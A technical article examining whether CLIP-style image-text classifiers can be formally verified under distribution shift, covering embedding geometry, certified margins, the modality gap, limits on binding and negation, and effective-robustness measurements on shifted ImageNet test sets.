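# Can the behaviour of CLIP-type image classifiers under distribution shift be formally checked?

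## How CLIP classifies an image and what there is to check

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that OpenAI published in 2021. It is the best-known contrastive image-text model, a type of model with one network for images and another for texts, trained to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. CLIP is often used to sort pictures into classes that the user names in plain words.

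A classifier that does well on a test set may do worse in use because the cameras, weather or subjects differ from those in the test set. Such a difference is called a distribution shift. Formally checking a classifier means proving a precise statement about its output for every input in a stated set, or finding an input for which the statement fails. How far this is possible for CLIP depends on how it assigns a class to an image.

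### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, 768 in one common version. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes eight versions trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Five use a ResNet, a convolutional network, as the image encoder, and three use a Vision Transformer, which processes the image as a sequence of patches. The model rescales every embedding to length one, so all embeddings lie on a sphere of radius one, and the inner product ⟨z, u⟩ of two embeddings equals the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

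Training runs on batches of N image-text pairs, with N = 32,768 in the original work. Write s_nm for the cosine similarity between image n and text m of a batch. The loss that training minimises, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, give in one line, is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_n { log( e^(s_nn/τ) / Σ_m e^(s_nm/τ) ) + log( e^(s_nn/τ) / Σ_m e^(s_mn/τ) ) }

The first logarithm compares image n's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to every caption in the batch. The second does the same for caption n across the images. The temperature τ sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity. The loss depends only on relative similarity, so a true pair does not need a cosine near 1 as long as the false pairs score lower. SigLIP, a later model of the same family, replaces the fractions in the loss with a sigmoid, but it also scores an image against a text by their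 inner product.

To build a classifier, the user writes a class prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a truck". The text encoder turns the prompt for class c into a vector u_c, the image encoder turns the picture into a vector z, and the prediction is the class with the largest ⟨z, u_c⟩. This classifier is called zero-shot because it needs no training on the task. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy by using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name. They gained another 3.5 points by averaging the embeddings of 80 prompts per class, among them "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}". They added the 80 text vectors for each class, rescaled the sum to length one, and used the result as u_c, so each class still had one vector.

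The prompt wording is part of the classifier, and changing it changes u_c considerably. Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023), in *Diversity and Diffusion*, compared plain prompts for the ImageNet classes with prompts that added words for size, position and photographic style. The average cosine similarity between embeddings of different wordings for the same class ranged from 0.70 to 0.88. A proof about a zero-shot classifier therefore holds for one fixed set of class prompts, and changing the template requires a new proof.

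### Flat boundaries and the distance to them

Once the text vectors are fixed, class c beats class c' exactly when

⟨z, u_c − u_c'⟩ > 0.

This condition is linear in z, so the vectors for which the two classes tie form a flat surface, or hyperplane, through the centre of the sphere. With K classes, the embeddings that lead to class c are those on class c's side of K − 1 such hyperplanes, so the sphere is divided into K cells bounded by hyperplanes. Radford and colleagues describe this as a linear classifier without a bias term, whose weights come from the text encoder. The cells cover the whole sphere, so an image of something outside the K classes is still assigned to one of them. The temperature multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change the cells.

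The image encoder is the hard part to analyse. Radford and colleagues' best-performing version takes in 336 × 336 pixels in three colours, or 338,688 numbers, and passes them through many layers of nonlinear operations. A reachable embedding is a vector that the image encoder produces for at least one possible image. Nobody has a usable description of the full set of reachable embeddings.

For a given z, on the other hand, the distance to the nearest boundary takes a line of algebra. The vector u_c − u_c' stands at right angles to the boundary between c and c'. Dividing it by its length gives a unit vector, and the inner product of z with that unit vector is the distance from z to the boundary. The numerator is the margin, the similarity to the predicted class minus the similarity to the rival. The distance to the edge of the cell is the smallest such value over all rivals:

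d(z) = min over c' ≠ c of (⟨z, u_c⟩ − ⟨z, u_c'⟩) / ‖u_c − u_c'‖, where ‖u_c − u_c'‖ = √(2 − 2⟨u_c, u_c'⟩).

Suppose a picture has similarity 0.29 to "a photo of a truck" and 0.25 to "a photo of a van", and the two texts have a cosine of 0.80. The margin is 0.04 and the difference between the text embeddings has length √0.40 ≈ 0.632, so the distance to the boundary between the two classes is 0.04/0.632 ≈ 0.063, or 3.6 degrees as an angle on the sphere. A class that scores below the runner-up can still have a closer boundary. For example, if a third class has a margin of 0.05 and its text has a cosine of 0.60 with the truck text, its boundary is at a distance of 0.05/0.894 ≈ 0.056.

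These invented numbers are on the generous side. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured one version of CLIP on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The average cosine was 0.26 between a picture and the text of its own class and 0.20 over all picture-text combinations. The median margin of the true class over its strongest rival was 0.005. With the same 0.80 between the two texts, that puts the boundary less than half a degree away. (The 0.80 is realistic: the spread of the class texts that Ren and colleagues report implies an average cosine of at most about 0.76, and close rivals are more alike than the average pair.)

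CLIP can assign a high probability to an answer that a small change in the image's embedding would overturn. Radford and colleagues capped the factor that multiplies the cosines at 100. With the factor at 100, if the cosine for "truck" is 0.04 higher than the cosine for "van", the model gives "truck" a probability of 98 percent against "van", even though rotating the image's embedding by 3.6 degrees can change the answer.

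More class names also mean more boundaries, and an extra name can shrink an existing cell but never enlarge it. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on the five insect classes of CIFAR-100 fell from 81.2 percent with only the insect names on the list to 57.0 percent when they added the other 95 class names.

Two ImageNet photographs of the same class are typically about 0.77 apart, twelve times the 0.063 distance to the boundary in the worked example. This estimate comes from Marwood and colleagues, who found an average cosine of 0.835 between a photograph and the centroid of its class, the rescaled average of the class's image embeddings. For unit vectors, the average cosine between two members of a group is the square of their average cosine with the centroid, here about 0.70, which corresponds to an angle of some 46 degrees. The spread varies with the collection. *What Makes ImageNet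 Look Unlike LAION* (2023) used the same kind of cosine to compare ImageNet with a set of web images, and found pictures of one class significantly less alike in the web set for almost two-thirds of the classes.

The classifier works despite this scatter because only movement at right angles to a boundary can change the predicted class. In 768 dimensions, a step of length 0.77 in a random direction has a typical component of about 0.03 along any one fixed direction, which is less than 0.063. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) reports 99.6 percent zero-shot accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs, but retrieving pictures of the same animal by image-to-image similarity scored only 87.1 on a 100-point precision measure. Two cats can differ in pose, background and lighting, and those differences run mostly parallel to the boundary between cat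 and dog. d(z) is the shortest distance out of the cell, so it matters when someone chooses the direction deliberately. It does not predict an error rate, because real photographs do not differ in random directions.

### The modality gap

A cosine of 0.26 for a matching image-text pair means an angle of 75 degrees, compared with 46 degrees between two photographs. Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate parts of the sphere, even for matching pairs. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. Marwood and colleagues found that a single hyperplane separates all their image embeddings from all their text embeddings.

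Other measurements of matching pairs roughly agree with the CIFAR-100 figure. Marwood and colleagues report 0.24 between ImageNet photographs and their class prompts. For COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean score of 30.48 after scaling, which is a cosine of about 0.30 if the scale factor is 100. Another measure of the gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, which *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports for six models. LAION is a large set of image-text pairs from the web, and OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP.

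| Model | Gap on LAION | Gap on COCO | Gap on ImageNet | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 60% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 73% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 63% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 72% |
| SigLIP | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 73% |
| SigLIP 2 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 75% |

The models with the widest gap are among the most accurate, so a narrow gap does not indicate a good classifier. The models also differ in many other ways.

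Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the random starting weights, which confine each encoder's output to a narrow cone, and to the loss, which keeps the cones apart during training. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including the loss alone, mismatched training pairs, too little training and an information bias in the data.

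Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that the gap mostly does not change which class wins, because the decision depends only on which similarity is largest. Their analysis treats the gap as a constant vector at right angles to the directions that carry meaning. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, show what happens when this holds only approximately. They moved all image embeddings and all text embeddings towards each other along the measured gap vector g. The gap shrank steadily, while accuracy first rose and then fell. The move adds a different amount to each class's score, depending on ⟨g, u_c⟩, so some images are reassigned to the classes that gain most. Over ten datasets, the rank correlation between this added amount and the number of images assigned to a class averaged 0.74.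 By the boundary formula, a common shift of the image embeddings leaves the margins unchanged only if it is at right angles to every u_c − u_c'. A check should therefore measure the margins, since the size of the gap is a poor substitute for them.

The gap between text and image embeddings also limits where a search for failures should look. *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) models a concept as a spherical cap, the set of all vectors whose cosine with the concept's text embedding exceeds a threshold. The best thresholds it reports lie between 0.90 and 0.95. Typical image-text cosines are only 0.24 to 0.30, so such a cap can contain many other texts but will contain hardly any photographs. A region meant to represent images therefore has to be built around image embeddings.

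### Three kinds of change

The requirement that a prediction stay the same after a small change can mean at least three things for a model like CLIP, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

A worst-case pixel change can be any alteration within a fixed size limit. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) define an adversarial image in the usual way, as a picture x' in which no pixel value differs from the original picture x by more than ε and for which the classifier's top class is not the true label y. A common ε is 4/255, or four steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. This limit defines the set of permitted pictures exactly, and the classifier must label all of them correctly, including those that only an attacker would construct. Zhang and colleagues report that such attacks can reduce CLIP's accuracy to zero.

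Natural changes such as fog, dusk, a worn lens or a drawing in place of a photograph can each alter most pixels by far more than 4/255 while a person still sees a truck. Nobody has an exact description of the set of all photographs of trucks in fog, so researchers mostly measure accuracy on samples. Zhang and colleagues treat robustness to natural changes as a separate problem from robustness to the pixel attacks they defend against.

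The third possibility is to move the embedding directly, from z to some nearby z', without starting from a change to the picture. This makes the mathematics easiest, because the region can be a ball and the boundaries are flat. But z' may not correspond to any picture. Dhimoïla and colleagues took the embedding of a picture of a ruby and added the text embedding of "is not red but blue", hoping to get the embedding of a sapphire. In tests, edits of this kind gave results outside the distribution of image embeddings, judging by the distance to the tenth-nearest real image. That distance does not show whether some strange arrangement of pixels would produce such a vector.

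The image encoder links the three. A pixel change too small to see can move the embedding far, while thick fog may barely move it in the direction that affects the classification.

### Certificates, counterexamples and what a method guarantees

A formal check starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the classifier must do on a given set of images or embeddings, called the input region. A counterexample is an input in that region on which the classifier violates the specification. A certificate is a proof that the region contains no counterexamples. Some certificates are exact, while others rely on random sampling and hold at a stated confidence level, such as 99.9 percent.

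A checking method is sound if it issues a certificate only when there is no counterexample. It is complete if, given enough computing time, it issues a certificate whenever there is no counterexample. To illustrate the difference with the truck example, let the region be all vectors within distance δ of z, and let the specification be that "truck" scores higher than "van" throughout the region.

One method uses the fact that a movement of length δ changes each of the two similarities by at most δ, and therefore the margin by at most 2δ. Since the margin is 0.04, it certifies every δ below 0.02. This method is sound but not complete, because it gives no certificate at δ = 0.05 although the true distance to the boundary is 0.063. A better method accounts for the two similarities changing together, which limits the change in the margin to δ‖u_c − u_c'‖, or 0.632δ. It certifies every δ below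 0.063 and, beyond that, can produce a vector on the wrong side, so it is both sound and complete for this region. Testing a thousand random vectors at δ = 0.10 will probably show no change of class, since most random directions miss the boundary, but a certificate based on that test would be false.

The exact method loses some precision when it is extended from vectors to pictures. Suppose a proof about the image encoder shows that every picture within 4/255 of the original has an embedding within 0.05 of z. The exact method then certifies all those pictures as well, and the result is sound even if many vectors in the ball are unreachable. If the proof gives only a radius of 0.10, the method finds a vector that the classifier would label "van", but there may be no permitted picture that produces it. The combined method is therefore sound but incomplete for pictures. If a counterexample is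 itself a picture, anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on it.

A certificate of this form also proves only that the label is stable. If the original picture shows a van and CLIP labels it "truck" by a wide margin, the same calculation proves that the wrong label will not change.

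## Stating the property, and whether any such model could satisfy it

A specification consists of an input region and a condition on the classifier's output, and the user has to choose both before any check can start.

### What must hold, and over which inputs

Four kinds of condition matter for a zero-shot classifier. In the table, z is any image embedding in the region and u_a is the text embedding of the prompt for a.

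| Condition | What must hold for every z in the region | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged label | ⟨z, u_c − u_c'⟩ > 0 for every rival c', where c is the label of a reference picture | A reference picture |
| Correct label | The same inequalities, with the true class in place of c | The true class throughout the region |
| Ordering of concepts | ⟨z, u_a − u_b⟩ > 0, for example "wheels" above "wings" on pictures of trucks | The right order |
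| Score below a threshold | ⟨z, u_a⟩ < τ, for example for "a pedestrian" on pictures of empty roads | The threshold τ |

These inequalities are all linear in z, so the algebra of flat boundaries applies to each. For instance, the threshold condition holds throughout a ball of radius δ around z if ⟨z, u_a⟩ + δ < τ.

The knowledge a person needs beforehand is harder to supply. It is safe to assume that a change of four brightness steps leaves the true class the same, but if the region runs from daylight to darkness, someone has to decide when the truck is no longer visible. The user also has to set the threshold τ on labelled pictures, because CLIP's training loss depends only on relative similarity and so does not fix a value for it.

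The region can be a pixel ball or a ball of embeddings, as before. It can also be a box, which gives each of the 768 entries of z a minimum and a maximum value and suits solvers for linear inequalities. Or it can be a path, such as a curve of embeddings from a scene by day to the same scene by night.

Finally, the region can be a family of probability distributions over pictures, and the condition then limits an error rate. Suppose a classifier errs on 2 percent of daylight pictures, 5 percent of fog pictures and 12 percent of night pictures. Its error rate is then at most 12 percent however the mixture of the three changes. This bound doesn't guarantee that any particular picture is classified correctly, and it doesn't apply to pictures of snow.

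### The embedding gap

A proof about a region of vectors may cover few of the real inputs that the region is meant to represent. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for text classifiers. In one example, a chatbot must admit to being a machine when a user asks, so a classifier has to recognise that question in any wording. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a region around the vector. But the encoder has no inverse, and most vectors in the region correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

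In their experiments, the verifier succeeded more often when the ball around a sentence was smaller, but fewer unseen sentences of the same class fell inside. They then generated variants of each sentence, embedded them and drew a box around the embeddings, rotated to fit more tightly. These boxes did better than the balls on both measures, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape.

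The encoder can also place a sentence with a different meaning inside the region. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about being human, and it produced a question about enjoying conversation. If such a sentence is inside a verified region, the proof guarantees the wrong answer for it.

Casadio and colleagues contrast text with computer vision, where every point in the space is a valid image. This is true of pixel arrays but not known to be true of CLIP's embeddings, so a check on those vectors may cover points that match no image, just as a check on sentence vectors may cover points that match no sentence.

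*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes a system that contains a neural network as u ∘ f ∘ e, where e turns a real object into numbers, f is the network and u turns the network's output into an answer. A proof about f is one lemma. A second lemma must extend it to u ∘ f ∘ e, and a third to the program that uses the answer. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a tool that links these stages of the proof and uses it to verify a car controller, which the paper describes as a toy scenario. If CLIP is checked at the level of embeddings, f is only the comparison with the class prompts and e is the entire image encoder, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the second lemma, which must account for e.

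Let P be the set of pictures the user cares about and R the region of vectors that the verifier checks.

| Result over R | When it carries over to P | What it means otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | R contains the embedding of every picture in P | The proof covers only those pictures in P whose embeddings lie in R |
| Counterexample | Some picture in P has exactly this embedding | R is too large to certify, but every picture in P may still satisfy the condition |

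Enlarging R makes it more likely to contain all the embeddings, but also adds more vectors that no picture produces. A certificate over a large R is therefore valuable but hard to get, because counterexamples are easy to find. A counterexample may mean little, since it may be one of the vectors that no picture produces.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a Pre-LayerNorm block, a standard component of transformers, can produce any output vector given the right input. This bears on which embeddings are reachable. The block adds a correction to its input vector and computes that correction from a rescaled copy of the input. The rescaled copy has a fixed length, so the correction has a limited size. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that a continuous map that moves every point of the space by at most a fixed distance reaches every point of the space.

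The theorem allows any real numbers as inputs, but pixel values run from 0 to 255, so it does not show that some picture produces a given embedding. Comparing the number of pictures with the number of embeddings does not show this either. There are about 10^815,642 possible pictures of 336 × 336 pixels and fewer than 10^7,399 vectors of 768 32-bit numbers. That is enough pictures to reach every vector, but nobody knows how the encoder distributes the pictures among the vectors.

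### Why nobody can write down "all realistic images"

A program must be able to test whether an image belongs to the region being checked. It can test whether any pixel differs from a given picture by more than 4/255, but not whether an image is "a realistic photograph of a truck". The obvious substitutes for that second condition all have defects.

A simple shape in pixel space is a poor way to define the set of realistic photographs. For example, a convex region that contains two photographs also contains their half-and-half blend, which looks like a double exposure.

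A box around the embeddings of sample photographs leaves out too many ordinary photographs. Suppose the box runs from the lowest to the highest value of each entry over 1,000 photographs. For any one entry, the next photograph from the same source has a 2/1,001 chance of setting a new extreme. Over 768 entries, that averages 1.5 new extremes per photograph, and one is enough to put a photograph outside the box. By the same reasoning, a user would need about 154,000 photographs to guarantee a 99 percent chance that the next one falls inside. That guarantee holds only for photographs from the same source, so it does not cover distribution shift.

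The user could instead use the model to define the region, for example as all embeddings within some angle of the average truck embedding. The check would then miss trucks that the encoder places outside the region, which are the failures it is supposed to find. A separate network that classifies pictures as realistic or unrealistic would also define a precise region, but its mistakes would become part of the specification.

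### Brody's proof about logical connectives

There may be specifications that no model comparing one image vector with one text vector can satisfy. Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, proves that no such model can satisfy one strict reading of "and", "or" and "not". This reading requires a cosine of exactly 1 between an image and every true description of it, including descriptions built with "and" or "or", and exactly −1 between an image and a false basic description.

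The proof uses a picture of a truck and a picture of a van. "A truck or a van" is true of both, so both pictures' vectors must point in the same direction as the vector for that text. "A truck" is true of the truck picture, so its vector must point in this direction too. But "a truck" is false of the van picture, so its vector must also point in the opposite direction, which is impossible.

Requiring a cosine of exactly 1 is very strict, and Brody leaves open what happens when the requirement is relaxed. The same argument gives a partial answer. Suppose a caption counts as true of a picture when the angle between them is at most θ, and false when it is at least 180° − θ. "A truck or a van" is true of both the truck picture and the van picture, so it is within θ of each. "A truck" is within θ of the truck picture, so it is at most 3θ from the van picture. But it is false of the van picture,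 so it must also be at least 180° − θ away. These conditions contradict each other whenever θ is below 45°, which corresponds to a required cosine above 0.71. CLIP's matching pairs are about 75° apart, so the proof does not apply to them.

A classifier needs only the weaker property that each true description scores higher than its negation. This can also fail when there are too many pictures for the embedding dimension. Take ten yes-or-no facts about a scene and one picture for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. For every subset of these pictures, some combination of "and", "or" and "not" describes exactly that subset. Description d beats its negation when ⟨z, u_d − u_not-d⟩ > 0, so a hyperplane through the centre of the sphere has to separate the subset from the rest. In 768 dimensions, such hyperplanes can separate every subset of a set of points from the rest only if the set has at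 most 768 points. With ten facts, the model must therefore rank some description wrongly, however well it is trained. With nine facts there are only 512 pictures, and if their embeddings are at right angles to one another, every subset is separable. The descriptions that fail may be long formulas that nobody would use as a prompt, so this limit matters more for general logical reasoning than for a short list of classes.

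### Binding, position and negation

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a broader claim about properties that users do want. They write i(·) for image embeddings and t(·) for text embeddings, and they list inequalities that an ideal model should satisfy. In slightly shortened form:

- Basic content: i(x)·t(x) > i(x)·t(y), and a picture of x and y scores higher with "x" than with an absent z. Pictures of the same object with different attributes are more alike than pictures of different objects.
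- Attribute binding: a picture of a red truck and a white van has a different embedding from a picture of a white truck and a red van.
- Spatial relations: pictures that share a location or relation are more alike than pictures that do not.
- Negation: t(x)·t(¬x) < t(y)·t(¬x), i(x)·t(¬x) < i(x)·t(y), and t(x)·t(y) < t(¬x)·t(¬y). The last inequality reflects that many pictures contain neither a chair nor a penguin.

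They argue that a model which satisfies the conditions on basic content cannot satisfy any of the other three groups.

For binding, they look for the best position of a picture with two objects. They choose the vector that maximises its similarity to the two single-object pictures minus its similarity to all others. If the vectors of all concepts roughly cancel out, the optimum is the rescaled sum i(x) + i(y). They then write a red truck as (1 − δ)i(truck) + p·t(red), where p depends only on the angle between "red" and the truck picture. If "red" is equally close to trucks and vans, and "white" is too, the sum for "red truck, white van" is

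(1 − δ)(i(truck) + i(van)) + p·t(red) + q·t(white).

The sum for "white truck, red van" has exactly the same terms, so the two pictures get the same embedding.

The argument about space compares three pictures of the same two objects. The first shares a location with the second and a relation with the third. Kang and colleagues remove the part common to all three embeddings and require the remainders to satisfy e₁·e₂ > 0 and e₁·e₃ > 0. They again maximise a sum of similarities and get e₃ = −e₂, so e₁·e₃ = −e₁·e₂ and the two products cannot both be positive. For negation, the same kind of maximisation gives t(¬x) = −i(x). Two negated texts are then as far apart as the two plain texts, which violates the last inequality.

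In each argument, Kang and colleagues replace the inequalities with the optimum of a sum, but arrangements that don't reach that optimum can also satisfy the inequalities. For the three pictures, both products are positive if e₁ = (p + q)/√2, e₂ = p and e₃ = q, where p and q are perpendicular vectors of equal length.

A similar construction works for negation. Give each concept x its own direction e_x, with all of these directions perpendicular to one another and to one extra direction w. Then set

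- picture of x: 0.6w + 0.8e_x
- text "x": e_x
- text "no x": 0.6w − 0.8e_x

A picture of x scores 0.8 with "x", 0 with the name of any other concept, −0.28 with "no x", and 0.36 with "no y" for any absent y. Two negated texts have a cosine of 0.36, and two plain texts have a cosine of 0. All the listed inequalities about negation hold, and the arrangement needs only one more dimension than the number of concepts. For a picture of several objects, the rescaled sum of their directions replaces e_x. Then "x" scores higher than "no x" for every object in the picture, as long as there are fewer than 16.

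*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) proves that embeddings can satisfy a reformulated set of conditions for binding. A picture must score higher with its own caption than with the caption of any different scene, and higher with any object it contains than with any object it lacks. When there are at least two more concepts than dimensions, vectors that meet these conditions exist for scenes of up to N/2 objects in N dimensions, which is 384 objects for N = 768. The construction mainly works by placing each picture's embedding on its own caption's embedding, which gives that pair a cosine of 1 and every other pair a lower one.

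Lo also describes a practical code. Each object and each attribute gets a random list of +1s and −1s, and "red truck" is the entry-by-entry product of the lists for "red" and "truck". The vector for a scene is the rescaled sum of such products. "Red truck" and "red van" are then nearly perpendicular, and in a scene of k objects the right caption scores about 2/k higher than the swapped one. With this code alone, one cannot tell which objects are present. Adding each object's own list to the sum fixes that but halves the margin to 1/k, or 0.5 for two objects.

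These statements concern where vectors could lie, and training might never put them there. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested this by training models with two encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes. With enough combinations of concepts in the training data, the models learned to bind concepts, even in combinations they had not seen. In CLIP, the embedding of a two-object image is close to a sum of two object vectors, which accounts for 75 to 84 percent of the variance on one set of rendered scenes. That agrees with the first step of Kang and colleagues' argument. But small classifiers trained on the summed vectors still identified the right objects 96 to 99 percent of the time, so the sum preserves the pairing of attribute and object. Uselis and colleagues attribute CLIP's failure to bind concepts to a mapping from concepts to objects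 so irregular that the image and text encoders probably do not learn the same one.

The failure itself is real. Kang and colleagues report that one version of CLIP scored 22.2 percent on a binding test where guessing gives 25 percent. Lo derives a limit that explains part of it. Since an image embedding has length one, the margin between two captions can never exceed the distance between their text embeddings:

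|⟨z, u_c − u_c'⟩| ≤ ‖u_c − u_c'‖.

This bound holds for every vector z of length one, so it applies to every possible picture, and there is no need to determine which vectors pictures can produce. A user can compute it from the prompts alone. For captions that differ only in which of two objects has which colour, the average distance was 0.237 in CLIP ViT-B/32. Lo took a benchmark that pairs true captions with slightly altered ones and sorted the pairs by this distance within each of 14 models. Accuracy rose from 58 percent in the tenth with the smallest distances to 93 percent in the tenth with the largest, though a large distance only permits a correct answer and does not guarantee one.

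Lo also proves that a text encoder ignoring word order gives a margin of exactly zero on such swaps, and that the margin can grow only if captions move away from a neutral list of the same words. The 18 models Lo measured used only about 25 to 35 percent of the separation this second limit allows. Training does little to increase this share, because a batch seldom contains both a caption and its swapped version.

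### A road with no pedestrian

A system might flag pedestrians by comparing an image with the prompts "a road with a pedestrian" and "a road with no pedestrian". These prompts share nearly all their words. If the text encoder gives little weight to "no", their embeddings lie close together, and the direction from one to the other may have little to do with whether the image contains a person. The certified radius is the margin divided by the distance between the text embeddings, so it can be large even when both are tiny. The user could then have a valid proof that the label is stable, even though the label does not reliably indicate whether a pedestrian is present.

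Published tests suggest that the risk is serious. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 short queries, such as one for a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. They used CLIP to search 25,000 photographs and had a multimodal language model judge the results. For 44.9 percent of the queries, the top photograph matched the scene and did not contain the excluded item.

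They then looked for information about negation inside the text encoder. A linear classifier on the fourth layer distinguished negated captions from plain ones with at least 99 percent accuracy, so the encoder does register the "no". Its weights define a direction W, and at every layer Sammani and colleagues moved the internal state h of a negated query towards the direction for that layer:

h ← (1 − α)h + αW‖h‖, with W scaled to length one.

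This steering raised the result from 44.9 to 54.3 percent, using 4,000 captions and no retraining of CLIP. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on 12 million examples reached 53.1 percent, but it scored slightly higher than steering with two smaller models as judges. In this experiment, steering therefore improved on plain CLIP, but neither method was clearly better than the other.

Steering also has mixed results in audio models that embed sounds and captions in a shared space. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that steering raised one model's accuracy at choosing among a few captions from 43.5 to 54.5 percent, while most others gained little. It improved search across a whole collection by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

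Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues treat negation as a region instead. They argue that no single vector can separate pictures without a cat from pictures with one by a positive margin. Their proof shows that a vector cannot have a clearly positive similarity to a large number of mutually perpendicular pictures. It overlooks the case where cats score below zero and everything else scores near zero. It also does not cover the construction with w above, where pictures of different objects share the component 0.6w and so have a cosine of 0.36 with one another instead of being perpendicular. Their method splits "a road but no pedestrian" into "a road", with embedding e_a, and "a pedestrian", with embedding e_n. It then finds the middle of the region that is close to e_a and outside a cap around e_n. With θ as the angle between the two texts and α as the angular radius of the caps, the middle is

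[ sin(α + θ/2) e_a − sin(α − θ/2) e_n ] / sin θ.

If the two texts have a cosine of 0.80 and the cap starts at a cosine of 0.90, this comes to 1.16e_a − 0.21e_n. Each picture's score is then 1.16 times its similarity to "a road" minus 0.21 times its similarity to "a pedestrian". On COCO, CLIP then ranked the right photograph first for 29.9 percent of negated queries, up from 25.0 percent and about level with the 29.8 percent for queries without negation. Sammani and colleagues criticise this kind of benchmark for counting only one photograph as right when several satisfy the query.

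Steering and the region method each produce a single new text vector, so both still score a picture with one inner product. They remain within the class of models that Kang and colleagues call incapable of negation. They improve on CLIP, but their accuracy is not close to perfect. The single inner product is convenient for a formal check, because the new vector replaces u_c and the boundaries stay flat.

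Kang and colleagues' remedy changes the rule. It keeps a vector for each word fragment and each image patch, computes a grid of 30 × 197 cosines and uses a small convolutional network to turn the grid into a score. Accuracy rose from 30.5 to 63.7 percent on a test of spatial relations and from 41.5 to 48.6 percent on a test of negation, where guessing would score 25 percent on both. But the score is no longer linear in one image embedding, so the distance formula no longer applies and a verifier has to analyse the extra network as well.

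Brody suggests using CLIP only to recognise basic categories and doing the logic outside it. In the road example, CLIP would score the image for "a pedestrian", and ordinary program code would apply the rule that a score below a threshold τ means no pedestrian. This specification has a flat boundary and needs no negated prompt. The user has to measure whether pictures with pedestrians score above τ, at dusk or in rain as well as by day.

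## Measuring accuracy under natural shift and bounding the error rate

Most of what researchers know about CLIP under natural shift comes from counting errors on samples.

### Effective robustness

Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with classifiers trained on ImageNet, using seven test sets that largely share ImageNet's classes but come from other sources. ImageNetV2 has new photographs, collected in the same way as the originals. ImageNet-Sketch has drawings, and ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and other renditions. ImageNet-A has photographs chosen because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual positions and places, and the last two sets consist of video frames. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on the ImageNet validation photographs. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted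 sets was up to 75 percent smaller for zero-shot CLIP than for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

Models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on the shifted sets, so a fair comparison has to allow for ImageNet accuracy. Radford and colleagues used a measure from earlier work by Taori and colleagues, effective robustness. It is the accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy that the model's ImageNet score predicts:

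effective robustness = a_shift − β(a_ImageNet)

The function β comes from ImageNet-trained models. If each accuracy a is replaced by log(a/(1 − a)), these models lie close to a straight line, and β is the prediction from that line. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, give accuracies for matching pairs of models, in percent:

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | ObjectNet | Sketch | A |
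|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | 76.2 | 64.3 | 37.7 | 32.6 | 25.2 | 2.7 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.3 | 56.1 | 68.0 | 44.2 | 41.1 | 29.4 |
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet | 84.2 | 74.1 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 38.1 | 50.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 77.8 | 53.5 | 48.5 | 49.4 |

A line through the four ImageNet-trained models that Wang and colleagues list predicts about 15 percent on ImageNet-Sketch for a model with 66.9 percent on ImageNet. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores 48.5 percent, so its effective robustness there is about 33 points. (The prediction is rough, because all four models score above 76 percent on ImageNet.)

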